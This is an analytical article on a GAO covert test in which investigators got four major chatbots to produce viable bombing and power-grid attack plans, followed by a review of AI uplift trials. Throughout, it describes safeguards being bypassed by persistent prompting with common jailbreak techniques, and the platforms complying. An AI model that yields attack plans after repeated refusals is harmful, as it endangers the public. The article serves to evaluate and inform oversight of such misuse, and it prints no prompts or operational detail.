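# Kevin Walsh's warning that AI agents could speed up attack planning

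## What did GAO test, and what did it find?

In November 2026 Kevin Walsh, a director at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), warned that artificial intelligence helps people plan attacks faster, and that the danger grows as AI agents gain autonomy. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, deciding for itself what to do next. Its autonomy is how much of the task it does without a person directing or approving each step. Walsh was presenting the results of an undercover exercise in which GAO investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan terrorist attacks. With each one, they produced a plan that GAO judged workable. The results appear in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and how well they support the warning depends partly on how GAO ran the four tests.

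GAO is the nonpartisan agency that audits and investigates for the US Congress. It mostly reviews the federal government's own work. Secretly testing private companies' products is somewhat unusual for it, as Walsh explained in remarks reported in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

### The request and the timetable

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked for the work. GAO addressed the report to her as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Joint Economic Committee, which has members from both chambers of Congress. According to FedScoop, she wanted GAO to describe how malicious use of commercial AI tools could worsen threats to national security and cause economic harm.

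GAO was asked to "describe" how misuse could happen, so it produced four worked examples. Measuring how often misuse would succeed, or how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do, would have required a much larger study of a different kind. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* that GAO made no recommendations.

The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to Mascaro's Associated Press story, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). GAO places the tests in "spring 2026". Investigators assigned the platforms to their scenarios in April, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They ran the tests in May, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail*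 (2026), which relays reporting by the broadcaster MS NOW. GAO dated the report 16 October and released it to the public on 18 November.

The headlines came roughly six months after the tests, so the findings describe the platforms as they stood in the spring. Companies update these products every few weeks, and all four companies told GAO that they had improved their models or safeguards since the tests.

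### Platforms, safeguards and covert tests

A generative AI platform is a service open to the public that produces text, images or other content in response to a user's prompts. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok. A prompt is whatever the user types in, such as a question, a description or a follow-up that refines the last answer. Follow-ups matter because they let a user who dislikes an answer try again with little effort.

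Safeguards are the measures a company uses to stop misuse of its platform. Some work before any harm is done. The company trains the underlying model to refuse certain requests and may add filters, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Others work afterwards, when the company detects a suspicious conversation through monitoring and deletes material or suspends the account. GAO reports encountering both kinds.

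In a covert test, investigators pose as ordinary users without the company's knowledge. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes the GAO team this way, and GAO says it "went undercover". Secrecy keeps a company from watching the auditor's account or tightening its filters during the audit, so the auditor can see how the product normally behaves.

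It also has a drawback, since nobody at the company observes the test as it happens. Outsiders have to rely largely on GAO's account, and Anthropic, for one, wrote that it could not verify the findings.

### The design, step by step

GAO first talked to experts about how someone might misuse AI, then chose two scenarios based on those discussions. One was the use of AI to help build an improvised explosive device, or homemade bomb, that would cause mass casualties. The other was an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. These scenarios correspond to the two parts of Hassan's request.

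GAO used usage statistics to choose the four most-used generative AI platforms as of April 2026. This was a sensible choice for a report to Congress, because it covers the products most people would use. It leaves out smaller services and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without a company monitoring the account. The four tests provide no evidence about either.

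GAO then randomly assigned each platform a scenario and a letter. Two platforms got the bombing scenario and two got the grid scenario, and GAO reported the results as Platform A to Platform D. It has not said which letter belongs to which company. For safety reasons, it also withheld the prompts and the specific instructions the platforms gave.

Random assignment stops investigators from steering a platform they suspect of being weak towards the scenario they expect to be easy. With only four platforms, though, it cannot make them comparable. There are six ways to assign two platforms to the bombing scenario and two to the grid scenario, and GAO tested only one. If Platform A had refused and Platform C had complied, nobody could have told whether A had better safeguards or a harder scenario.

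GAO's investigators ran one test on each of four platforms. FedScoop reports that Walsh described a discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 GAO prompts. According to company representatives, about a third of the prompts drew benign answers, about a third drew refusals, and about a third drew a redirection towards something less harmful.

Those thirds add up to roughly the whole and seem to omit the plan that GAO obtained, most likely because of rounding. Three or four damaging answers among 300 would be about one percent, too few to appear in a breakdown into thirds. The company's figures and GAO's result can therefore both be right, but a platform's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of its defence against someone who keeps trying.

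SpaceXAI noted that GAO had used a paid US account. According to Raw Story, the company said such accounts have a lower risk profile and different moderation rules. If so, a test on a free or foreign account might have gone differently. But it wouldn't be unusual for an attacker to have a paid account.

### The four plans

All four platforms produced information that someone could use to carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. GAO adds that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The 12-hour figure covers only producing the plan, not GAO's later work of checking it or anything an attacker would have to do in the physical world.

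Platforms A and B each produced a plan for a vehicle bomb. Platform C produced a plan for a drone attack on the electrical grid, and Platform D produced one for a firearms attack on the grid. These descriptions follow GAO's own table, and Mascaro and ABC News describe the grid tests the same way. FedScoop instead wrote that both grid plans involved drones.

Each of the four plans named a specific location in a major US city. Both bombing plans gave an exact date and time, the firearms plan gave only a season, and the drone plan gave no timing. The grid plans also came with visual material, including a map.

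GAO's prompts triggered the safeguards on all four platforms, but the investigators got past them on every platform. GAO describes its methods only as common techniques for bypassing safeguards, so the result did not depend on a new discovery by specialists.

One row of GAO's table records whether each platform denied requests, removed information or suspended the account. Every platform gets a "yes", which can mean quite different things. A suspension, unlike a refusal, may come after the user has the information. Raw Story reports that every platform refused at first, that one locked GAO's account only after handing over the information, and that another erased parts of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake. A late suspension stops the user from asking for more and may alert the company, but it doesn't affect a plan the user has already saved.

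### How GAO checked the plans

Language models can write plans that read well but wouldn't work, so GAO had to test the plans without building a bomb or damaging a substation. It worked with experts to decide which parts of each plan it could safely validate, then checked those parts through research, surveillance and interviews.

The investigators consulted the commander of a bomb squad at a fire department in a major metropolitan area about the bombing plans, according to ABC News. Walsh said the experts GAO approached had confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the suggested attacks on the grid would have an effect. Investigators also visited sites to compare the plans with the places they described.

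The visits turned up mistakes. Mascaro reported that one map showed roads in the wrong places and that investigators found high walls at another location that would have made the targets hard to see. One would expect such mistakes from a system that builds its picture of a place from text and images rather than direct observation. GAO still counted all four plans as viable.

Whether that was fair depends on what "viable" means, and GAO's definition is modest. In the wording Lichtenberg quotes, a plan is viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions" in it. GAO did not try every step. A plan with a misplaced road can still be viable in this sense, because the person following it could notice the error and adjust. The known mistakes are only those GAO found in the parts it checked, and the number in the rest is unknown.

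A plan that is viable under this definition could still be likely to fail. Suppose a plan has ten steps and a person has a 90 percent chance of completing each one. The person would likely be able to do any single step, but the chance of completing all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Real plans don't have such exact probabilities, and a person who fails a step can often try again, which would raise the figure. But even good expert opinion on the parts of a plan is weaker evidence than a trial of the whole plan, which GAO could not run.

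Despite these limitations, the verification is the strongest part of the study. GAO showed the output to explosives professionals and visited the sites. Many demonstrations of AI misuse stop once the model has produced something alarming, without checking whether the output is any good.

### How much four tests can show

All four attempts succeeded. Lichtenberg reported Walsh's caution that the testing does not represent "a statistically significant sample", meaning that four cases are too few to generalise from.

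If each attempt to get a plan out of a platform succeeds with the same probability, *p*, independently of the others, the chance of four successes in a row is *p*⁴. The standard exact 95 percent interval includes every value of *p* that would produce a result this extreme at least 2.5 percent of the time. Solving *p*⁴ = 0.025 gives a lower limit of about 0.40.

The interval runs from about 40 percent to 100 percent, so GAO's results are compatible with investigators failing more often than they succeed. If the true success rate were one half, one in sixteen such studies would find four successes in four attempts, which is only somewhat unusual. To raise the bottom of the interval to 90 percent, GAO would have needed about 35 successes and no failures.

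Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it assumes that all four attempts had the same probability of success. Two concerned bombs and two concerned the grid, on four products with different safeguards, and there is no reason to think the odds were equal across them. The bombing scenario alone had two successes in two attempts, for which the same method puts the lower limit at about 16 percent. For any one platform there was a single attempt, and the lower limit falls to 2.5 percent, which is little guide to how a repeat would go.

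The attempts were probably not independent either. If the same investigators worked on several platforms, what they learned on one would have helped them on the next. That would make the four results weaker evidence than four independent ones.

GAO's investigators kept prompting the platforms after refusals, and they counted an attempt as a success if they had a plan by the end. Repeated prompting makes a damaging answer much more likely. Suppose that a platform gives a damaging answer to only one prompt in a hundred, and that each prompt is independent of the others. Over 300 prompts, the chance of at least one damaging answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This is only a rough illustration, because a plan needs more than one such answer and prompts in a real conversation are not independent. But it shows that a platform could refuse or deflect nearly every prompt and still fail GAO's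 test.

This doesn't make the test unfair. Someone who wants to kill people has every reason to persist, so it matters whether the safeguards hold for a whole day of trying. But the test doesn't show what would happen with casual users, or how often the platforms comply with dangerous requests in general. GAO's investigators played the role of an "ordinary user", which tells us little about their skill. A less experienced person might have needed longer than 12 hours, or given up.

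The sample size hardly matters for the narrower claim that a determined user *could* get a viable plan from each of these four platforms in the spring of 2026, because one success on each is enough to show it. GAO concluded something close to this in its summary. According to Lichtenberg, GAO's report cites a June statement in which Anthropic said that every safeguard in use across the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). A reader who already accepted that statement would have expected something like four out of four. The experts' checks and the time it took to get the plans are newer information.

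GAO's test also lacked a comparison group working without AI, and a larger sample would not have fixed that. The test therefore could not measure uplift, which is how much better or faster someone does a harmful task with AI than with the means they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. Measuring uplift takes at least two groups. One team would get the scenario and an AI platform, while another team of similar skill would get the same scenario, the same number of hours and a search engine. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which team wrote them, and the difference between the grades would be the uplift.

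The companies raised this objection themselves, and GAO concedes part of it. On the summary page for *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO acknowledges that the information in the plans was not new and says AI's contribution was how quickly the platforms put it together. Its four tests timed the platforms but did not time anyone working without one.

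## What did Walsh say?

Kevin Walsh is GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, according to ABC News. He and April Gamble are the two contacts listed on GAO's report about the four tests, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

Walsh had worked on AI before and was a contact for GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), which counted the AI projects that 11 agencies had reported. Their generative AI projects rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. His background in computer systems and the controls on them gives his views on safeguards some weight, but he was passing on what outside experts had told GAO about whether a bomb would go off.

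Walsh discussed the tests in a 12-minute video that GAO released with the report, in comments to reporters, and in press interviews. The four companies had a chance to respond to the report, but not to his interviews, and GAO printed their comments in the report's appendices.

Some of Walsh's remarks restate GAO's findings, and others interpret them or make forecasts. Readers can check the findings against the tests, but they need other evidence to judge the forecasts.

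### Safeguards and speed

Walsh was bluntest about the safeguards. According to FedScoop, he said the investigators had obtained the harmful material they wanted, which meant that "in this case, those safeguards didn't work". This is a finding, and by saying "in this case" he limited it to the tests GAO ran.

Walsh knew that the safeguards had some effect. He said of one company's breakdown of GAO's 300-odd prompts, "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" But he thought the plan produced at the end mattered more.

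That standard suits a determined attacker, but it is too strict for judging how safeguards affect everyone who might try. Suppose 100 people try to get an attack plan and 80 give up after repeated refusals. The safeguards prevented 80 plans, even though they failed against the other 20 people. GAO's investigators were never going to give up early, so their tests could not detect this effect.

Walsh also said, in paraphrase, that AI helps people act faster. GAO similarly writes in the report's summary that advances in generative AI let malicious actors pursue their aims "faster and more efficiently". That sentence comes from the part explaining why GAO did the study, so it was a premise rather than something the tests set out to prove.

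GAO writes on the report's web page that the platforms produced the plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Only the figure of hours comes from the tests, so the comparison with weeks or months is an interpretation.

Faster planning also speeds up only part of an attack. If planning takes a month and everything else takes five, cutting the planning to a day shortens the whole effort by about a sixth. The saving would matter far more to someone whose work was mostly planning.

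In the same passage, GAO also claims that AI fills gaps in the knowledge of less-skilled people. This could matter more than speed, because a lack of expertise may be all that stops some people from planning an attack, whereas a faster plan helps those who would have managed without AI. The tests don't show how often that is the case, because GAO did not compare skilled users with unskilled ones.

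### How the investigators reacted

Walsh also described how the investigators reacted to what the chatbots gave them. Without a firm quotation, we can't put much weight on how strong the reaction was.

If the output surprised the investigators, it was more detailed or easier to get than they had expected. Their surprise is mildly informative, since investigators are probably harder to impress than the average user. It suggests that other officials may be underestimating these products too.

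How informative the four successes are depends on what the investigators expected. Suppose one of them had estimated beforehand that each platform had a 20 percent chance of producing a viable plan. If the four attempts were independent, the chance of four successes would then be 0.2⁴, or one in 625. Such an unlikely result would be a strong reason to think the 20 percent estimate was wrong. An investigator who had estimated 90 percent would have put the chance of four successes at about 66 percent and learned very little. An account of how people felt after the tests doesn't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

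Surprise is a poor guide to danger. An unworkable plan can alarm someone who can't spot the flaw, while a workable one might not surprise a bomb disposal expert who finds everything in it familiar. GAO seems to have understood this, since it took the bombing plans to a bomb squad commander instead of relying on its own staff's impressions. The commander's assessment is better evidence about the plans than the investigators' reaction, which is mostly evidence about the investigators themselves.

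A director giving interviews is also more likely to mention colleagues who were shocked than those who were unconcerned. The reactions that reached the public could therefore have been stronger than the typical one, even if Walsh exaggerated nothing.

### "Not fully in the control"

In GAO's video, Walsh said the results were evidence that "these products are not fully in the control" of the companies operating them, FedScoop reports. This is his interpretation of the results, and it could mean several things.

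On the mildest reading, the products sometimes produce output that their makers have tried to prevent. The tests clearly support that.

The tests don't support the stronger reading that the companies couldn't stop the misuse even if they noticed it. A company can suspend an account, change its filters or withdraw a model. If it does so too late, it could in principle act sooner.

The investigators sent the prompts and pushed past the AI's refusals, so any control the companies lost went to their users. The AI did not act on its own, though some readers might also take the phrase that way.

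The mild reading is also the one that fits GAO's earlier work. *Malicious use of generative AI*, a short GAO explainer, notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and others have found that nobody can fully secure any AI system. If that is right, "not fully in the control" applies to every AI product on the market. It would be more useful to know how much control a company has, but Walsh's phrase doesn't specify that. It would fit both a platform that produces a plan after ten minutes and one that does so only after 11 hours.

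### Judging a user's motive

Walsh explained the failures by saying that the platforms are built to assist people, and "that assistance will help good guys, and it'll help bad guys". He added that working out "the morals or the cause behind the question" is "currently beyond this technology".

This is also an interpretation, and a mostly fair one. GAO makes the same point more cautiously in its explainer, writing that generative AI "cannot easily distinguish" harmless requests from malicious ones. A human expert who saw only the question would have the same difficulty, because a chemistry student and a bomber can type exactly the same words.

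Even a very good detector of bad intentions would flag mostly harmless people, because so few of the people asking intend harm. Suppose that 10 million people ask about explosives and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 99 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. A company that refused everyone flagged would turn away about a thousand harmless users for each attacker. These numbers are made up, but the problem is the same whenever attackers are rare.

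That is costly for a company selling a helpful product. GAO notes on its page for the explainer that developers' incentives mostly favour improving performance over working on problems such as malicious use. Walsh's remark about an "assistive product" suggests the same, although he presents the problem as a limit of the technology. It may partly be a commercial choice about how many legitimate users to inconvenience.

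The motive argument works well for a single general question about chemistry, but it is weaker as an explanation of what happened in GAO's tests. Hardly anyone with an innocent purpose needs a finished plan with a method and a named target. A platform doesn't need to know the user's motive to refuse such a request, because the content of the answer is reason enough.

Guessing what a person wants from an ambiguous question may stay hard for a long time. Recognising an attack plan while the platform is writing it is a separate problem, and it looks easier to solve. GAO has withheld its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how obvious the purpose was at each step, but Walsh's account probably understates how avoidable the failures were.

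### A "growing risk"

Walsh told reporters that the companies had assured GAO they were concerned about misuse and were researching it. But he said GAO had concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" and that its misuse is "a growing risk to our nation", as quoted by ABC News.

Walsh introduced this with "we conclude", so he was speaking for GAO. He said "I think" when he commented that the failed safeguards were "kind of the story here". A speaker's choice of pronoun isn't conclusive, but it helps separate GAO's position from his own commentary.

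The claim that the technology "can be dangerous" follows fairly directly from the tests. In a passage of the report that FedScoop quotes, GAO says more dramatically that its investigators "could have caused grave harm" if they had been malicious and carried out the plans. Both statements describe possible harm without estimating its probability.

The word "growing" is harder to justify from these tests, because GAO tested each platform only once, in one spring. To show growth from testing alone, GAO would have to repeat the tests with scenarios of similar difficulty and investigators of similar skill, and find that the plans had become better or easier to get.

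Even that would cover only part of the risk, which is roughly the number of people who try multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm a success would do. If twice as many people try but better safeguards halve their chance of success, the risk stays the same. The improvements that the companies say they have made since the spring would lower the chance of success. The number of people trying may well be rising as more people use AI, but GAO's tests did not measure that.

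Cases from outside the tests show that people do attempt this kind of misuse. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports that an AI company disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. A handful of incidents can't establish how fast this misuse is growing, or how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. "Growing" is best treated as GAO's plausible judgement about a trend.

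### The warning about agents

Walsh doesn't mention AI agents in any of the remarks quoted so far. His warning about them, again reported in paraphrase, is that the risk grows as they gain autonomy. It is unclear from the paraphrase whether he meant that today's agents already make attacks easier or that future ones will. Either way, the warning is a forecast about what happens as the technology changes.

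Walsh's warning goes beyond what GAO tested, because a person directed the work throughout the tests. To test his forecast, GAO would have needed to run the same scenario with systems with different levels of autonomy and compare the results. GAO does not mention agents in its summary of findings. The report includes a background overview of types of AI capabilities, but the overview does not present test results.

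GAO had been writing about agents for some time before Walsh gave his warning. In an older explainer, it listed preventing the misuse of agents among the open questions for policymakers. At that point, GAO considered agents limited to specific purposes such as software development and driving.

The agency's view had changed by November 2026. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a separate report from the same month, identifies an emerging trend of attackers using agents to carry out several stages of a cyberattack "with minimal human input". Walsh's forecast is consistent with that finding and extends it to physical attacks, where an agent can do the research and planning but somebody still has to build the bomb or fly the drone.

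## Does AI make attack planning faster?

GAO said the platforms found no new information but combined existing information into plans in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO timed only the work done with the platforms and did not measure how long the same planning would take without them.

The word "faster" also covers three different effects. AI can save search time for someone who would have found and combined the material anyway. It can make up for missing expertise, so that someone who would have got stuck or made a fatal mistake can complete a plan. And if planning becomes quicker or easier, more people may try it.

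Researchers can measure how much time AI saves just by timing people as they plan. To measure how much less expertise people need with AI, they have to compare plans made with and without it by equally unskilled people. Experiments can't show whether AI would lead more people to attempt attacks, because volunteers in a study aren't deciding whether to attack anyone, so researchers have to count real plots instead.

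Speed by itself may matter least. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) break the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors: attempts, success and severity. Planning time isn't one of these factors, so faster planning increases expected harm only if it raises at least one of them.

Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI-assisted planning probably raises both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. They are less sure about severity, because a plan doesn't remove the physical barriers to carrying out an attack. They also warn that these judgements cover only the direction of the change, so a 2 percent rise in attempts would fit them as well as a doubling.

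### The missing comparison

No team planned the same attacks without AI, so the "weeks or months" figure must come from another source. GAO doesn't name one in the summary of its methods or beside the claim on its web page.

The claim probably comes from the judgement of the experts GAO consulted or of its own investigators. They are sensible people to ask, but they would have been estimating how long a task takes someone else under hypothetical conditions, and people often misjudge how long even their own work takes.

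The comparison may also mix working time with calendar time, since 12 hours sounds like the first and "weeks or months" sounds like the second. A 12-hour job takes 12 days for someone who spends an hour on it each evening. If GAO meant full-time work, two weeks is about 80 hours, and AI made the job roughly seven times faster. Three months is about 500 hours, which would make it more than 40 times faster.

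Records of past plots would be a poor substitute for a group working without AI. The length of a plot is calendar time, and the plotters may spend much of it waiting for money, an occasion or the nerve to act. Investigators can often date a plot only from something they can observe, such as a purchase or a message, which may come long after the thinking began. Slow plots also give the police more chances to step in, so foiled plots are probably slower than the rest.

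A proper comparison would have needed only a few teams, because GAO claims such a large difference. For example, out of eight teams of similar skill, four could be randomly assigned to use AI and four to use a search engine. If AI made no difference, each of the 70 possible sets of first four finishers would be equally likely, so the chance that all four AI teams would finish ahead of all the others is one in 70, or about 1.4 percent. That result would therefore be decent evidence that AI saves time.

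The result wouldn't take months either. The organisers could stop timing after 40 hours, knowing that any team still working needed longer.

### How a trial measures uplift

GAO's tests could not measure uplift, the advantage that AI gives over other means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the term most commonly refers to a change in human capability or performance from access to AI. GAO's claim is about speed, but uplift could also mean a better plan or a greater chance of finishing.

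In a controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who works with AI, because people who choose to use it may already be more skilled or more motivated. The others can still use the internet, but researchers have to block the AI summaries that search engines now show.

Under blind scoring, graders don't know who used AI, so that knowledge can't lead them to favour fluent writing. Participants always know whether they have AI, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Those who have it may therefore try harder or expect to do better.

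Finally, the researchers calculate the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5 percent. A result that isn't significant may mean that AI has no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one.

### Trials of plans and desk work

The early trials found no significant advantage from using AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage on tasks related to biological threats. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the think tank RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without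 AI. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, so the result is very weak evidence about the products GAO tested.

Gupta and colleagues ran the trial that comes closest to GAO's scenarios, testing a pre-release Amazon model. They had 527 non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The trial excluded people with a degree in the relevant field, but participants in every scenario except the nuclear one had taken at least one relevant college course. Each participant played a fictional attacker whose target and type of weapon were already fixed.

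Some participants planned with a search engine and others with the model. Another group planned with the search engine one day and used the model to revise their plans the next. At least two technical experts and two specialists in fields such as terrorism or law enforcement graded each plan without knowing whether the participants had used AI.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people used AI to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to revise one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The chemical plans improved somewhat when revised with AI, in their practical rather than their scientific parts, and the biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift.

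Falling short of such a strict standard doesn't prove that AI had no effect. In the same study, experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the type of weapon. The chemical plans had the highest share but still showed no confirmed uplift. A model can evidently impress specialists without making its users' plans measurably better than those of people with a search engine. This is a problem for GAO's findings, because its experts saw only plans made with AI and couldn't tell whether AI had improved them.

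The graders also expected most of the AI-assisted plans to fail. By the lowest of the experts' average estimates, the chance of successfully delivering the weapon ranged from 7 percent for the biological plans to 23 percent for the radiological ones. These percentages don't apply to GAO's scenarios, which involve weapons that are much easier to make, but they show that graders can find expert-level instructions in a plan and still think it will probably fail.

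Amazon tested its own model, so the results call for some caution, although blind grading limits how much the company's interests could have affected the scores. Gupta and colleagues retested the model after changes to its training and filters, and it no longer crossed their thresholds.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 biology novices hard questions and design problems solvable at a desk, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87).

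The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets of questions for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result reflects less badly on them than it might seem.

Thirteen hours is close to the limit of GAO's tests, and the novices without AI also had ample time but still did far worse. People who are merely slower should catch up when they have enough time, so this suggests that the AI made up for missing knowledge as well as saving time. Safeguards made little difference, with almost 90 percent of participants reporting little trouble getting information with potentially dangerous uses.

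The study has weaknesses. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 mostly did one coding task each. The questions also had correct answers, which makes accuracy easy to measure, but an attack plan has many parts that depend on one another, and four good answers out of five may not be enough.

### Trials of hands-on work

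Most of this advantage disappeared in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks as they worked on tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

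Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

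Hong and colleagues also recorded how long the novices took. Those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, a statistically significant difference. There was no significant difference in time on the other tasks or on the core sequence as a whole. The novices could work on several tasks at once, so the dates are only a rough guide to speed.

The novices with AI also submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as everyone else. The gain in speed is real but limited, because someone who orders the wrong materials has to order again.

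Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish. Both forecasts were too high, the one for the AI group by a factor of five. If GAO's "weeks or months" came from expert judgement, their error is a good reason to want a measurement instead.

Over the eight weeks, the novices with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

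Direct measurements of speed are scarce, but *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports one from outside biology. Five researchers tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, sometimes with AI agents and sometimes without, and finished sooner with the agents. Reproducing a paper somewhat resembles attack planning, because much of the work is reading, combining sources and getting past obstacles. But all five researchers were co-authors of the study and knew which result would be interesting, which may have biased the comparison.

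### Do the biology results carry over?

GAO's scenarios involved homemade bombs and attacks on the electrical grid. These attacks take less specialised knowledge than making a virus, so a person with only a search engine would probably do better, leaving less for AI to add. But the stages after planning are also easier, so a usable plan is more likely to end in an attack.

AI probably helps attack planners more with desk work than with hands-on work, as it may in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the results of Zhang and colleagues with those of Hong and colleagues, and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. GAO tested only the digital part. Its experts judged that the bombs would detonate if built as described, but nobody tested whether a novice could build one.

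The small effects found in the laboratory may also understate what current models can do. Both biology studies used models from around the middle of 2025, while GAO tested newer ones in the spring of 2026. Newer models are generally more capable, and a long trial is always somewhat out of date by the time its results appear.

AI very likely speeds up the desk work in a plan like GAO's, and it probably saves more time for novices than for experts. It could cut the work from months to hours for someone who starts out knowing nothing, but a reduction that large would be surprising for a competent person with a search engine and a few free days.

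Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss misuse in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to guide. They write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than that the models would help. A company can be unable to rule out a danger because it is real, or because the company's tests aren't good enough to tell.

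Bengio and colleagues' sections on malicious use cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. None focuses on conventional bombs or physical attacks on the grid, so GAO was studying an area that has had less attention. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Early evidence like GAO's four tests creates this dilemma.

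### What a faster plan saves

In a hypothetical 12-week plot, planning takes four weeks and everything else takes eight. If AI cut the planning to a single day, making it 28 times faster, the whole plot would shrink by about a third, from 84 days to 57.

Speeding up planning further would barely help this attacker. Even instant planning would save only one more day, because the other eight weeks would remain.

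The attacker saves less time if the plan contains mistakes that take time to fix. GAO found such mistakes, including roads in the wrong places on a map. If errors added two weeks to the later stages of the invented plot, it would take 71 days, a saving of only 15 percent. The attacker could also keep using the chatbot during those stages, which might shorten them, but the laboratory results suggest that this help would be modest, at least with the models of 2025.

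A shorter plot could still be more dangerous, even if the attack itself is no better, because investigators and relatives have less time to notice it. If the invented plot has a 1 percent chance of discovery each day, it has about a 43 percent chance of going unnoticed for 84 days. If it takes only 57 days, that chance rises to 56 percent.

But AI probably saves time at a stage when discovery is less likely, because somebody reading at home attracts less attention than somebody acquiring materials. If the daily risk of discovery is 0.2 percent during planning and 1 percent afterwards, cutting the planning to a day raises the chance of going unnoticed only from 54 to 57 percent.

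Using a chatbot adds a risk of discovery, because the company may be monitoring the conversation. If there is a 10 percent chance that the company spots the planning and alerts the police in time, the attacker's chance of going unnoticed falls to 51 percent. The plot would be faster than the one without AI but slightly more likely to fail. All these percentages are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the danger from faster planning depends on how well companies monitor their platforms and how they respond to what they find.

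Kempkey and colleagues are concerned that AI can give attackers guidance that adapts to their situation, as a human adviser would, while letting them keep the secrecy of working alone. Fewer people would then know about the plot, whether or not AI made the planning faster.

### Attackers who used chatbots

The cases that ABC News reports from Florida, Canada and Yemen show that people with violent aims use chatbots. To show that the gunmen planned faster because of AI, an investigator would need to know what the chatbot told them that they hadn't already worked out, and whether it changed what they did. A shooting takes less technical knowledge than building a bomb, so AI can add less to the planning. AI might matter in other ways, such as by encouraging someone who was hesitating, but a trial of planning skills wouldn't detect that.

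In the Yemen case, which Anthropic disclosed in its September 2026 threat report, the users had AI and still failed to build missiles. That fits the view that physical barriers remain after the planning is done. But missiles are among the hardest weapons to build, so the failure is weak evidence that people using AI would also fail to build simpler ones.

Some attackers would use chatbots even if AI gave them no help. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026. If a quarter of a country's adults use a chatbot, and attackers are as likely as other adults to use one, about a quarter of its attackers will be chatbot users. As chatbots become as common as search engines, investigators will learn less from an attacker's chatbot history about whether the chatbot made a difference.

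The public cases aren't a fair sample either. Cases usually become public because an attack took place or a company chose to disclose what it had found. The news would rarely cover someone who gave up after a chatbot refused to help, or someone whose use of AI nobody discovered.

Chat logs could eventually provide some of the missing evidence on speed. A log records each question, its answer and when the person asked it, which is more than investigators can usually learn about someone who planned from books and websites. With enough logs from criminal cases, researchers could measure how long planning with AI takes outside a test. To tell whether AI made planning faster, they would also need comparable records from attackers who planned without it.

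## Would more autonomous agents raise the risk?

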